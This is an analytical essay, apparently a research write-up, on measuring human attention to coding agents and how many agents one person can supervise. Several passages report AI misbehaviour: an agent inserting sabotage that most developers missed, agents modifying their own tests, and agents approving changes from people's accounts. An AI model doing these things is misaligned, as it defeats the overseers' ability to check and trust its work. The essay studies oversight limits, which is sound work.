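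Among the sources with per-person figures, OpenAI's workers are the heaviest users, but most of them also have few agents running in a typical hour. The median worker's 2.5 hours of agent turns, spread over an eight-hour day, average 0.3 agents running at any moment. Yet nearly nine in ten of these workers ran two or more agents at some point in the week. A time-weighted mean, which METR has calculated for its own staff, would describe a typical hour better than any of these peaks.

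## How can logs show how much attention the person gave?

Logs record what a person typed, approved and stopped, but not what she read. They can still show the most attention she could have given, because her time and the agents' time are both measured in hours.

### A ceiling on attended time

Suppose a person can attend to only one agent at a time. Each hour of her attention then covers at most one agent-hour. If her agents work for H agent-hours and she attends to them for L hours:

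Attended share of agent time ≤ L ÷ H

| Case | Agent-hours | Hours of attention | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer's three-agent morning | 5 | 50 minutes | 17% |
| OpenAI's research organisation, per working hour | 3.1 | 1 | 32% |
| OpenAI workers at the 99th percentile, per day | 71 | 8 | 11% |

The 3.1 comes from OpenAI's September post on research acceleration, and the 71 from the Codex study by Johnston and colleagues. The eight hours of attention are a generous assumption. Both OpenAI ceilings are based on people doing nothing all day except watching agents. For a researcher who spends half her day in meetings, the 32% ceiling drops to 16%.

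The ceiling for a group can be lower than its ratio suggests. If ten researchers each work one day and run 31 agent-workdays between them, they could attend to at most 10 of the 31, or 32%. But if five of them run no agents, only the other five have agents to watch, and the ceiling is 5 of the 31, or 16%. Agent use at OpenAI is uneven enough that the true ceiling is probably below 32%. Longer workdays would have the opposite effect. If all ten researchers watched agents for ten hours instead of eight, they could attend to 100 of the 248 agent-hours, or 40%.

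The formula covers only attention given while an agent is working. The programmer might spend five minutes reading changes that took an agent an hour to make. That review may be the most useful attention she gives, but it comes after the agent has acted. It also takes up some of her hours, so she can attend to a smaller share of the agents' working time as it happens.

The ceiling also does not depend on when the agents ran. A researcher with one agent running around the clock could watch nearly everything it did until she went home, then nothing for the next sixteen hours.

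### When one glance covers several agents

People sometimes look at several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers who ran coding sessions in parallel. Ten had arranged their screens so that they could see every active session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen and switched between them.

If a glance at k agents counts as attention to all of them, the ceiling rises to k × L ÷ H, up to a maximum of 100%. If agents did 3.1 agent-hours of work per hour, a researcher who kept three agents in view all day could cover 97% of it. To cover all of 71 agent-hours in an eight-hour day, she would need to keep nine agents in view the whole time, and no agent could run after she left.

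But a glance shows much less than reading does. The developers who kept several sessions on screen had small windows and easily missed fine detail. Some watched a spinning icon to tell whether an agent was still working. Developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, even though these needed an immediate response, and they sometimes discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

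Long and colleagues then built a dashboard and tested it with 16 developers. Throughput on short coding tasks rose by 63%, but the developers' sense of control and their ratings of how well they redirected the agents didn't improve significantly. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, we would expect this result if a dashboard shows which agent needs attention but not whether its work is any good.

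An analyst should separate the time an agent was in view from the time someone was reading its work. Assuming that a person can attend to only one agent at a time is reasonable for reading, but too strict for noticing that an agent has stopped.

### METR's ten-minute windows

In a February 2026 study, Amy Deng of METR tried to estimate how many hours seven of METR's technical staff had actually spent working with AI, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts they produced in January. She needed this estimate to work out how much time AI had saved them. Measuring the time taken for each task was no longer enough because, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, many developers now use agents on several tasks at once.

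Deng divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person wrote to several sessions during it. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the day's successful results without AI. Deng divided this estimate by the person's time to get a "time savings factor".

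Suppose the programmer writes to agent A at 9:02, to B at 9:07 and to C at 9:31. Her messages fall in two ten-minute windows, so the method counts 20 minutes of her attention. If an engineer would have needed three hours to produce the results, the factor is 9.

For the heaviest user, whom the study calls Technical Staff A, Deng also calculated a factor for each session. To do this, Deng divided each ten-minute window equally among the sessions the user wrote to in it, so n sessions received 10 ÷ n minutes each. In the programmer's case, sessions A and B would get five minutes each and session C would get ten.

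The study also measured each person's mean concurrency, M. Someone who attended to one agent whenever any was active would cover 1 ÷ M of the agents' time, which gives each person a rough ceiling:

| Staff member | Mean top-level agents | Mean agents, with subagents | Ceiling on attended share | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 36% | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 64% | 6.3 |
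| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 68% | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 80% | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 78% | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 72% | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 93% | 2.1 |

All of these people except A could, in principle, have followed most of what their agents did. The means may be slightly high, because METR's *Coding Agent Transcript Analysis Pipeline*, a public version of the method, counts a session as active until more than ten minutes pass without activity. An agent that finishes and waits eight minutes for its next instruction still counts as active.

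A also often had ten or more terminal sessions open, although his mean concurrency was 2.74. Open terminals are a poor measure of concurrency because an agent in one may have finished or be waiting for him. If A had ten terminals open and his usual 2.32 top-level agents active, fewer than a quarter of the terminals had an agent at work. Even the 2.74 may overstate useful work, because METR notes that the agents he ran in a loop could keep going without doing real work.

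The time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, including statistical uncertainty. Deng calls them "soft upper bounds" on how much more productive AI made these people. One reason is that people give agents tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Of eight code contributions that one staff member assessed, 3.5 were work that wouldn't have been done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated human time. The language model's time estimates also tended to be too high. They were longer than people's estimates for most of the 34 tasks used to check the model, and they were for an unspecialised engineer, although staff usually work on what they know best. When several staff estimated their own speed-up for a few days, every estimate was below the study's figure.

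The factors also leave out work done without Claude Code. A person who is four times as fast for four hours and no faster for the other four is 2.5 times as fast over the whole day. The bound is soft, though, because someone might save even more time with AI tools that the transcripts don't cover.

Higher concurrency was correlated with higher time savings, but this doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings. With only seven people, A's unusual habits also strongly influence the pattern.

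### What the windows miss

The method is easy to test on cases where we know the right answer. In these examples, windows start at 10:00, 10:10 and so on:

| What the programmer does | Her attention | Time counted |
|---|---|---|
| Types "yes" and goes to lunch | A few seconds | 10 minutes |
| Sends messages at 10:09 and 10:11, then leaves | About 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reads a change for 35 minutes, then types "looks good" | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
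| Writes a plan elsewhere for 40 minutes, then sends it | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reads for 25 minutes and has nothing to say | 25 minutes | None |

One short message counts as ten minutes of attention, and silent reading isn't counted. These errors may roughly cancel out for someone who chats with an agent all morning, but that is less likely for someone who writes a detailed plan, leaves the agent alone for two hours and then reads the result. Technical Staff A worked somewhat like this, writing detailed plans that sometimes let agents run for one to three hours or more. If the ten-minute windows missed much of his reading, his estimated time with AI was too low and his savings factor was too high.

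An analyst can check how much the result depends on the window length, which is a setting in METR's pipeline. Shortening the window from ten minutes to five halves the time counted for an isolated message but doesn't change the total for someone who types continuously. If a person's total falls by nearly half, most of it came from isolated messages, and it is a poor measure of attention.

Splitting a shared window equally among sessions can also misstate how much attention each agent got. Suppose the programmer types "continue" to A and B, then spends eight minutes discussing a design with C. An equal split of the ten-minute window gives each session 3 minutes 20 seconds. The total is reasonable, but the split doesn't show that C got most of her attention.

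The most extreme session in the study shows how much splitting time between sessions can matter. A used two messages to ask an agent to assess 23 software tools against a specification, a job that the language model estimated would take a person 785 minutes. The session's savings factor was 196, which implies about 4 minutes of human time. Two 10-minute windows, each split among five sessions, would give that result. Without the split, the human time would be 20 minutes and the factor about 39. Neither time includes any that A may have spent silently reading the assessment.

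The windows also depend on separating typed messages from automated ones, but the "user" label can include automated messages and leave out human input. According to METR's documentation, Claude Code stores some human input, such as a refusal to allow a tool call, on the assistant's side, so an analyst who looks only for "user" messages will miss it.

Estimates made without transcripts are weaker still. Epoch AI adapted METR's approach to contributions in a public code repository, where it had to infer the days people worked from the times they saved changes. It had no record of actual working time to check the result against.

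### Approvals and interruptions

Approvals and interruptions are more specific than time windows, because each one shows that a person responded to a particular agent. In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that both changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the tool about ten times.

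Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway through. Experienced users let it work, watch what it does and step in when necessary. If so, automatic approval doesn't mean the person has stopped paying attention.

The same numbers would arise if experienced users paid less attention and reacted only once trouble became obvious. A person may answer email for twenty minutes, come back to find that the agent has misunderstood the task, and stop it. A count of interruptions would include hers in the same way as one by someone who had read every line.

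The reasons for interrupting fit both readings. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing technical context or a correction, which usually requires having read something. In another 17%, the person interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A person can notice a delay without following the work, and the developers Long and colleagues interviewed treated an unexpected delay as a reason to look.

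Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than attention. They may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users may interrupt less because they can refuse a bad action at the permission prompt. The Decoder fairly describes the increase in intervention as small, since experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

The delay between an agent's first mistake and the interruption would help distinguish the two readings. If the agent opens the wrong file at 10:02, a programmer who stops it at 10:03 was probably watching, and one who stops it at 10:40 probably wasn't. Claude Code's records include the times, but someone would still have to judge when the mistake began. Until someone has measured this delay, I wouldn't treat a rising interruption rate as evidence of closer supervision.

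Manual approval isn't strong evidence of attention either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Someone who approves two hundred requests in an afternoon may give the work less thought than someone who carefully reviews the result once.

### The same interruption rate with less attention

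Interruption rates also have the wrong denominator for measuring attention per agent-hour. They count turns, which vary in length and can overlap. Here are three people, each of whom is present for one hour:

| | Short turns, one agent | Long turns, one agent | Long turns, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each turn | 3 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Turns in the hour | 20 | 4 | 16 |
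| Agent-hours | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of turns interrupted | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Interruptions per agent-hour | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Most attention per agent-hour | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |

The first two columns differ in the length of turns. From the first to the second, the share of turns interrupted almost doubles, but interruptions per agent-hour fall by nearly two-thirds. Dividing by agent-hours instead of turns corrects for the difference in turn length.

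It doesn't correct for overlap. The second and third people interrupt equally often by either measure, but the third has four agents running at once and can give each agent-hour at most 15 minutes of undivided attention. To see the difference, an analyst has to link each turn to the person who started it and check which turns overlapped. Published interruption rates aren't calculated this way.

A falling number of interventions is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have watched less closely, or the agent may have needed less correction.

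### Human involvement and decisions

Anthropic's upper bound for human involvement, 73% of API tool calls, averages over very different tasks. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks.

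Being involved "in some way" requires much less than paying attention. Claude judged each call from its context, including the earlier conversation, so a person who gave an instruction and left could still appear to be involved many calls later. The 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement Claude could look for in that context. It doesn't include any review customers do afterwards in systems that Anthropic can't see.

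Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examined who decides what the agent does. It covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

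The share of decisions the person made is useful evidence of control, and it is related to how much the agents did between messages. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when the person made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

But the share of decisions a person makes doesn't measure how much attention they gave. The programmer could make every planning decision in her first message and then leave. She could also watch an agent for an hour, agree with every choice it made and be credited with none of the execution decisions. People are least likely to watch sessions that run from a single prompt without a conversation or that are embedded in automated tools, and the study excludes both kinds.

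The amount of text gives a better idea of the attention needed. Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. That takes about ten minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average adult speed for non-fiction that Long and colleagues cite. For users the study rated as experts at the task, the average was 3,200 words, which takes more than 13 minutes. Code probably takes longer to read. A person running several agents can't read all of that as it appears, so we usually need to know which parts she chose to read.

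The study also reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, which Anthropic specifies is time the agent was running, not hands-on time. A user who ran only one session at a time and attended to it for five of those hours would have covered at most a quarter of the agent's time.

### Who read the code before it was merged?

Developers leave another trace when they review finished work. They usually propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which others can discuss and approve before someone merges them. Many projects do this in public, so researchers can count reviews without access to anyone's conversations with an agent.

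Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found that 44.3% of 230 agent-written pull requests, merged by developers or agents in public projects in May and early June 2026, had no human reviewer. The share with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, but the sample is too small to rank the six products reliably.

Amplifying doesn't count a pull request's author as a reviewer, and Claude Code often works through the developer's own account. If a developer reads every line her agent wrote and merges the change herself, the record therefore shows no reviewer. Amplifying takes a high merge rate with few reviews as a sign that agents merge their own work, but developers who read the code before merging it would produce the same data.

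*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. In its sample of public projects, that developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. The share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. Different definitions could explain much of the gap between this and Amplifying's later figure of 44.3%, though the two also sampled different projects.

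A review may not involve a person. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent-written pull requests received a review, but 58% of those reviews involved only agents. People therefore left a visible review on about 30% of the pull requests, and about a quarter of people's comments were commands to an agent.

Even fewer pull requests show a person changing the result. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand and found that 79% had no visible feedback loop and no changes by a reviewer. But a person who read the code and found nothing wrong would leave the same record, and people may have settled any problems with the agent before it opened the pull request. When people discuss agents' code, they may put in more work than usual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations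 in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

A person can't spend longer reviewing an open pull request than the time between when it is opened and when it is merged. In Amplifying's sample, that time was 11 minutes or less for half of the merged pull requests from Codex.

Review logs can't prove whether a person read the code, because people can read it without recording a review and agents can submit approvals from a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London financial software company where agents used people's accounts. From 3 to 16 October 2026, developers and agents merged 263 changes into the main code, excluding a bot's routine updates to software libraries. Each change had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them the only approval came from the technical lead's account,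 and an agent had submitted it.

Manji, the technical lead, made some of those decisions personally and left others to agents, but kept no record of which were which. The company therefore can't tell from the 71 approvals how many of the decisions a human made.

The approvals from the company's two other engineers are also hard to interpret. One of them used agents to read changes, run tests and draft reviews, then checked the findings before posting. One afternoon, an engineer approved eight related pull requests in about ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. The record doesn't show how closely anyone read the code, although a measure based on the number or length of reviews would suggest a lot of attention.

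Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only people approve changes, and recording each decision through a channel that agents can't use. These measures would show who approved a change, but Manji had to ask reviewers how much they had read. Asked to rate from 1 to 5 whether they had read and understood every changed line, one of the two engineers answered 3 and the other 4.

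## How many agents can one person supervise?

The number depends on how long each agent can safely go without attention and how much attention it then needs. In the early 2000s, researchers studying people who controlled several robots turned this idea into a formula. For coding agents, the formula gives anything from barely one agent to more than ten, largely because some work takes far longer to check.

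### Neglect time and interaction time

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

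FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

Suppose each agent at the online shop works for 12 minutes before the programmer has to step in for 3 minutes. Fan-out is (12 + 3) ÷ 3 = 5. While one agent works, she can spend 3 minutes on each of the other four and return to the first when its 12 minutes are up.

Each agent takes 3 of every 15 minutes, or 20% of her time. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot's attention demand, and fan-out is 1 divided by it, which here is 5. If agents stop while she deals with them, only four of the five are working at any moment, so she gets 4 agent-hours for each hour of attention. In that case, fan-out is one higher than the ratio of agent-hours to attended hours.

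A long neglect time isn't always an advantage. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble, but doesn't make the robot better. Giving an agent a slower model would do the same. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that can run alone for a long time but needs instructions in formal logic, which take so long to write that the person saves no time. Likewise, a programmer who spends an hour writing a detailed specification so that an agent can work alone for two hours has a fan-out of only 3.

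### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers took the average number of moving robots as the fan-out. All the robots had the same controls, but they handled obstacles differently:

| Robot | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
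|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

People could run more robots when the robots were smarter or the maze was easier. The best robots had nearly twice the fan-out in the more open maze, so no single number of robots per person would have been right even within this one experiment.

Motivation also affected how many robots participants ran. Before the researchers introduced prizes, some ran only a few although they could clearly have managed more. Most people today run one or two agents, and they too may be able to supervise more.

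Interaction time is hard to measure because people spend most of it thinking, so Olsen and Wood calculated it by dividing the time that robots stayed active by the fan-out. The result was about the same for all three kinds of robot, as the formula predicts when the controls are identical. This is a consistency check on the formula, not an independent measurement of interaction time.

Fan-out also depended on the robots' speed. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, they ran into trouble sooner and fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. Similarly, if a faster model let the programmer's agents finish in 6 minutes instead of 12, her fan-out would fall from 5 to 3. She would still get through 20 results an hour, because each takes her 3 minutes to check. Once she is fully occupied, faster agents reduce the number she needs but don't increase how much work she can check.

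### When several agents need her at once

The figure of five assumes that the agents take turns neatly. In practice, two may finish in the same minute, and one of them has to wait. A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. Let the 12 and 3 minutes be averages around which the actual times vary at random (with an exponential distribution), and assume that she always goes straight to the next agent that needs her:

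| Agents | Average number working | Average wait for her | Share of her time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | None | 20% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.4 minutes | 55% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 minutes | 69% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.7 minutes | 80% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 9.8 minutes | 97% |

Going from five agents to eight raises the average number working by less than one and more than doubles the wait. However many she starts, that average can't exceed four. She may also want some slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she should stop at four agents.

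Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the fan-out formula:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one, plus the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The time the operator takes to recover the context counts as part of IT. With 3 minutes of waiting, the programmer's fan-out falls from 5 to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

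The formula is conservative because it treats an agent's waiting as time lost to the operator, who may have been helping another agent. Waiting also grows with the number of agents, so a WT measured with four agents isn't valid for eight. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula to give an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not an exact prediction.

The experiment had 12 participants, nine of whom were military officers or in officer training. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and the other with 13. Each person used one of four displays, with three people per display. These ranged from a table of text to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

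The longest delays came from failing to notice a problem, and averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with an aircraft and 35 seconds for waiting in the queue. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and by 36% even with the most automated display.

The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only when the operator wasn't busy with anything else. Operators were therefore losing track of aircraft they had time to attend to, so more spare time wouldn't have been enough.

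One display made things worse by highlighting periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggesting changes to the schedule. In the busier session, people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these people weren't effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

Only three people used each display, so the comparisons between displays are weak. The experiment also didn't test the predicted limits, since nobody supervised more than four aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying the specific results to other fields. But people who supervise coding agents also seem to have trouble noticing changes. Of the 16 developers who tested ParallelPilot, the dashboard for coding agents, 11 said they had missed changes in their agents' status in their usual work.

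### The cost of switching

Each time the programmer turns to another agent, she has to remember what she asked for, find out what the agent has tried and work out why. Olsen and Goodrich thought this effort was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They expected the effort to grow with the number of robots, and to be greater when the robots had different abilities.

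The speed test in the maze gives some support for this. Olsen and Wood calculated that each interaction took 40% more effort when people ran an average of 4.4 bouncing robots than when they ran 1.6. The controls were the same, so the increase probably came from keeping track of the robots and switching between them. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this extra work in the aircraft experiment because they could see when an operator selected an aircraft, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

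Even a little time spent switching between agents lowers fan-out noticeably. If every agent beyond the first adds half a minute to each of the programmer's 3-minute interactions, fan-out falls from 5 to about 3.7, before counting any waiting time.

Developers describe the same difficulty. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 of them. One would concentrate on one window and then be unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Another developer said that following several features at once left the brain "fried quickly". Half of the 14 kept written notes of decisions and results so that they could resume the work later. These accounts illustrate the difficulty but don't measure how large it is.

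People may also need longer to return to code they never understood well. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot and had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own code and extended it without an agent. The agent raised productivity but harmed understanding. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) adds that the agent group's early advantage largely disappeared in the extension task. The study didn't involve parallel agents, but someone who runs five has even less time to understand what each has written.

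### ParallelPilot and faster work

The test of ParallelPilot is the most direct experiment here on developers who supervise several agents. Each of the 16 developers worked on one small app with the dashboard and another without it, for up to 20 minutes each. The order varied, and each app had six tickets, or requested changes. Long and colleagues found:

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
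|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "I felt in control" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The 63% gain mentioned earlier is in tickets per minute, while the number of tickets completed rose by 36%. The last two ratings didn't change significantly. People also said that switching between sessions disrupted them less, but 20 minutes is too short to show how hard it is to return to a task after lunch or the next day.

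It isn't clear which part of the tool helped. Besides monitoring agents, ParallelPilot identified which tickets depended on one another and suggested an order. With or without the tool, developers spent about a quarter of their time planning and the rest monitoring, and both phases were shorter with it.

The experiment also couldn't have found a high limit. In each app, two tickets changed the same file and another depended on an earlier one, so at most four agents could usefully work at once. Olsen and Wood call this "task saturation", where the task can't use more robots even though the person could supervise them. It may be common in real software projects, since 14 of the 16 developers had previously had agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. One interviewee found that sorting out such overlaps took longer than doing the work in sequence.

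A more serious limitation is that nobody had to review or merge the code. The researchers confirmed that completed tickets matched real changes, but they didn't measure how well people checked the agents' work. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. The study shows that people can keep more agents busy with a better overview, but not that they can supervise more agents well.

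Some participants felt that the dashboard took them further from the code. Without it, they had refreshed their memory of each agent's work every time they checked on that agent. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Another preferred to work without it, partly because they feared losing control.

### Errors that people miss

Experiments on missed errors have mostly used a single agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with an obvious failure, or code with a hidden defect that still passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the obvious failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

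Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

More detail about an agent's steps doesn't necessarily help people supervise it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps and summaries. A design that focused on the steps gave people useful context but could also give them a reason to trust the agent too much.

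None of these experiments varied the number of agents, so they don't show how many more errors a person misses with four agents than with one. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects while watching only one agent, and we have little reason to expect them to do better with four.

### An agent that doesn't stop

Fan-out is easiest to measure when a robot that needs help stops moving. Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot in a maze, giving it a goal and waiting until it stopped making progress. They found that this overestimated how long people left robots alone, partly because people saw a dead end coming and redirected the robot early.

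A coding agent may keep working after it goes wrong. An agent that has misunderstood which invoices are affected can edit files, run tests and report progress for half an hour, and its log will look like the log of an agent doing well. Unlike the players, who could see the maze's dead ends from above, the programmer has to read the agent's work to find the mistake.

Neglect time measured by activity therefore overstates how long she can safely leave an agent alone. If her agents run for 30 minutes before they stop, the formula gives a fan-out of 11. If they often make a mistake after 9 minutes, she can run only 4 and still catch most mistakes early. ParallelPilot flags an agent when it finishes, hits an error, asks a question or gets stuck. It doesn't flag an agent that works steadily on the wrong thing until the agent reports that it has finished.

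She doesn't know in advance when an agent will go wrong, so in practice she has to choose how often to look. If each check takes 3 minutes and mistakes happen at random times, her choice has these effects:

| Time between checks | Fan-out | How long a mistake runs, if every check catches it | How long it runs, if each check has a 50% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
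| 12 minutes | 5 | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 11 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |

The number of agents a person can supervise depends partly on how much wrong work she is willing to accept. Half an hour of bad edits on a separate copy of the code may do little harm, because she can discard them. An agent that can email customers needs a check before it acts, even if it rarely makes mistakes.

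Good automatic tests make agents more like the robots in the maze, because they make hidden mistakes show up as failures. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* points out that coding agents may modify their own tests, so a passing test isn't always reliable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing output alone and need to assess what an agent does while it is running. If so, an agent can safely be left alone for less time than it takes to finish, and one person can supervise fewer agents than they can start and review afterwards.

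### Work that takes longer to check than to do

The formula also uses one interaction time for every task, which may suit identical robots but not agents with very different jobs. Here are three tasks that each take an agent 12 minutes:

| Task | Time to check | Fan-out for tasks of this kind | Share of her time per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable, with good tests | 1 minute | 13 | 8% |
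| Correct the date on overseas invoices | 3 minutes | 5 | 20% |
| Design a new payment system | 30 minutes | 1.4 | 71% |

If she runs one agent on each kind of task, supervising them takes 99% of her time, so she can supervise three. Averaging the three fan-outs would give an estimate of more than six. For a mixed set of tasks, it's better to add up the share of her time each agent takes and keep the total below 100%.

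Checking can easily take longer than the work itself. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. Even at the slowest writing speed and the fastest reading speed, each minute of writing takes 3.5 minutes to read. Someone who read every line would have a fan-out of about 1.3. The real figure is probably higher, since agents also spend time searching and running tests, but a person who reads everything still can't supervise many agents.

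*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* mentions a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000 after they started using agents. At 20 to 40 lines a minute, reading a week's output once would take between 4 and 17 hours. Another developer in the same source reported a backlog because agents produced changes faster than people could review them.

People can supervise more agents by reading only the risky parts of the work and relying on tests for the rest. This is often sensible, but it lowers the standard of checking, so a claim that one person can supervise ten agents should include what that person checks.

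### Can an orchestrator do the checking?

The programmer could also have an orchestrator check its subagents' work and bring her only the combined result. If each result combines four subtasks and takes her 5 minutes to check, she can check 12 results in an hour. Those results cover 48 subtasks, compared with the 20 tasks she could check one at a time. She would also have fewer interruptions and fewer contexts to recover.

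An orchestrator could save her still more time through review by exception, showing her only the results it flags as doubtful. If it flags one result in ten, and each takes her 3 minutes to review, she could cover 200 results an hour by reviewing 20 of them.

Developers already delegate some of their supervision to agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, found that developers delegated review more extensively than any other part of supervision. They also set up some checks to run automatically.

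Agent review can catch mistakes. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a pilot of 20 pairs of turns in which a model from one company reviewed the work of a coding agent from another. The reviewers raised some material issues, but the pilot did not measure whether the software ended up better.

An agent that reviews a similar agent's work may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of subagents' results are wrong and a reviewer misses one error in five. One review leaves 2% of results wrong. Three reviewers that missed errors independently would leave only 0.08%. But if all three use the same model and miss the same errors, 2% of results are still wrong, even though the log records three approvals. A reviewer from another company may have different weaknesses, but companies may also train their models on similar data and in similar ways.

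Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* reviewed code themselves after several rounds of agent review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". This is a good reason to keep people involved. Others used agents for routine checks so they could concentrate on the rest. Developers also did some of the supervision themselves so that they would still understand the work.

The orchestrator's summary can also leave out the detail that would have made the programmer suspicious. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) tested a supervising agent that shortens what other agents read. When a single item exceeded 200,000 characters, the supervisor risked omitting or inventing critical details. The benefits of shorter text generally outweighed the losses, but the tests measured whether the agents succeeded and how many tokens they saved. A person looking for the agents' mistakes may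 need details that the agents didn't need to complete their tasks.

Review by exception also increases the number of errors that nobody sees, even if the error rate stays the same. Assume that 5% of results are wrong, and that the programmer and the orchestrator would each catch 80% of the errors in the results they check. If she checks 20 results an hour herself, she misses one error every five hours. If the orchestrator screens 200 results an hour, it misses two errors every hour. She can't notice these misses unless she sometimes checks results that the orchestrator has approved.

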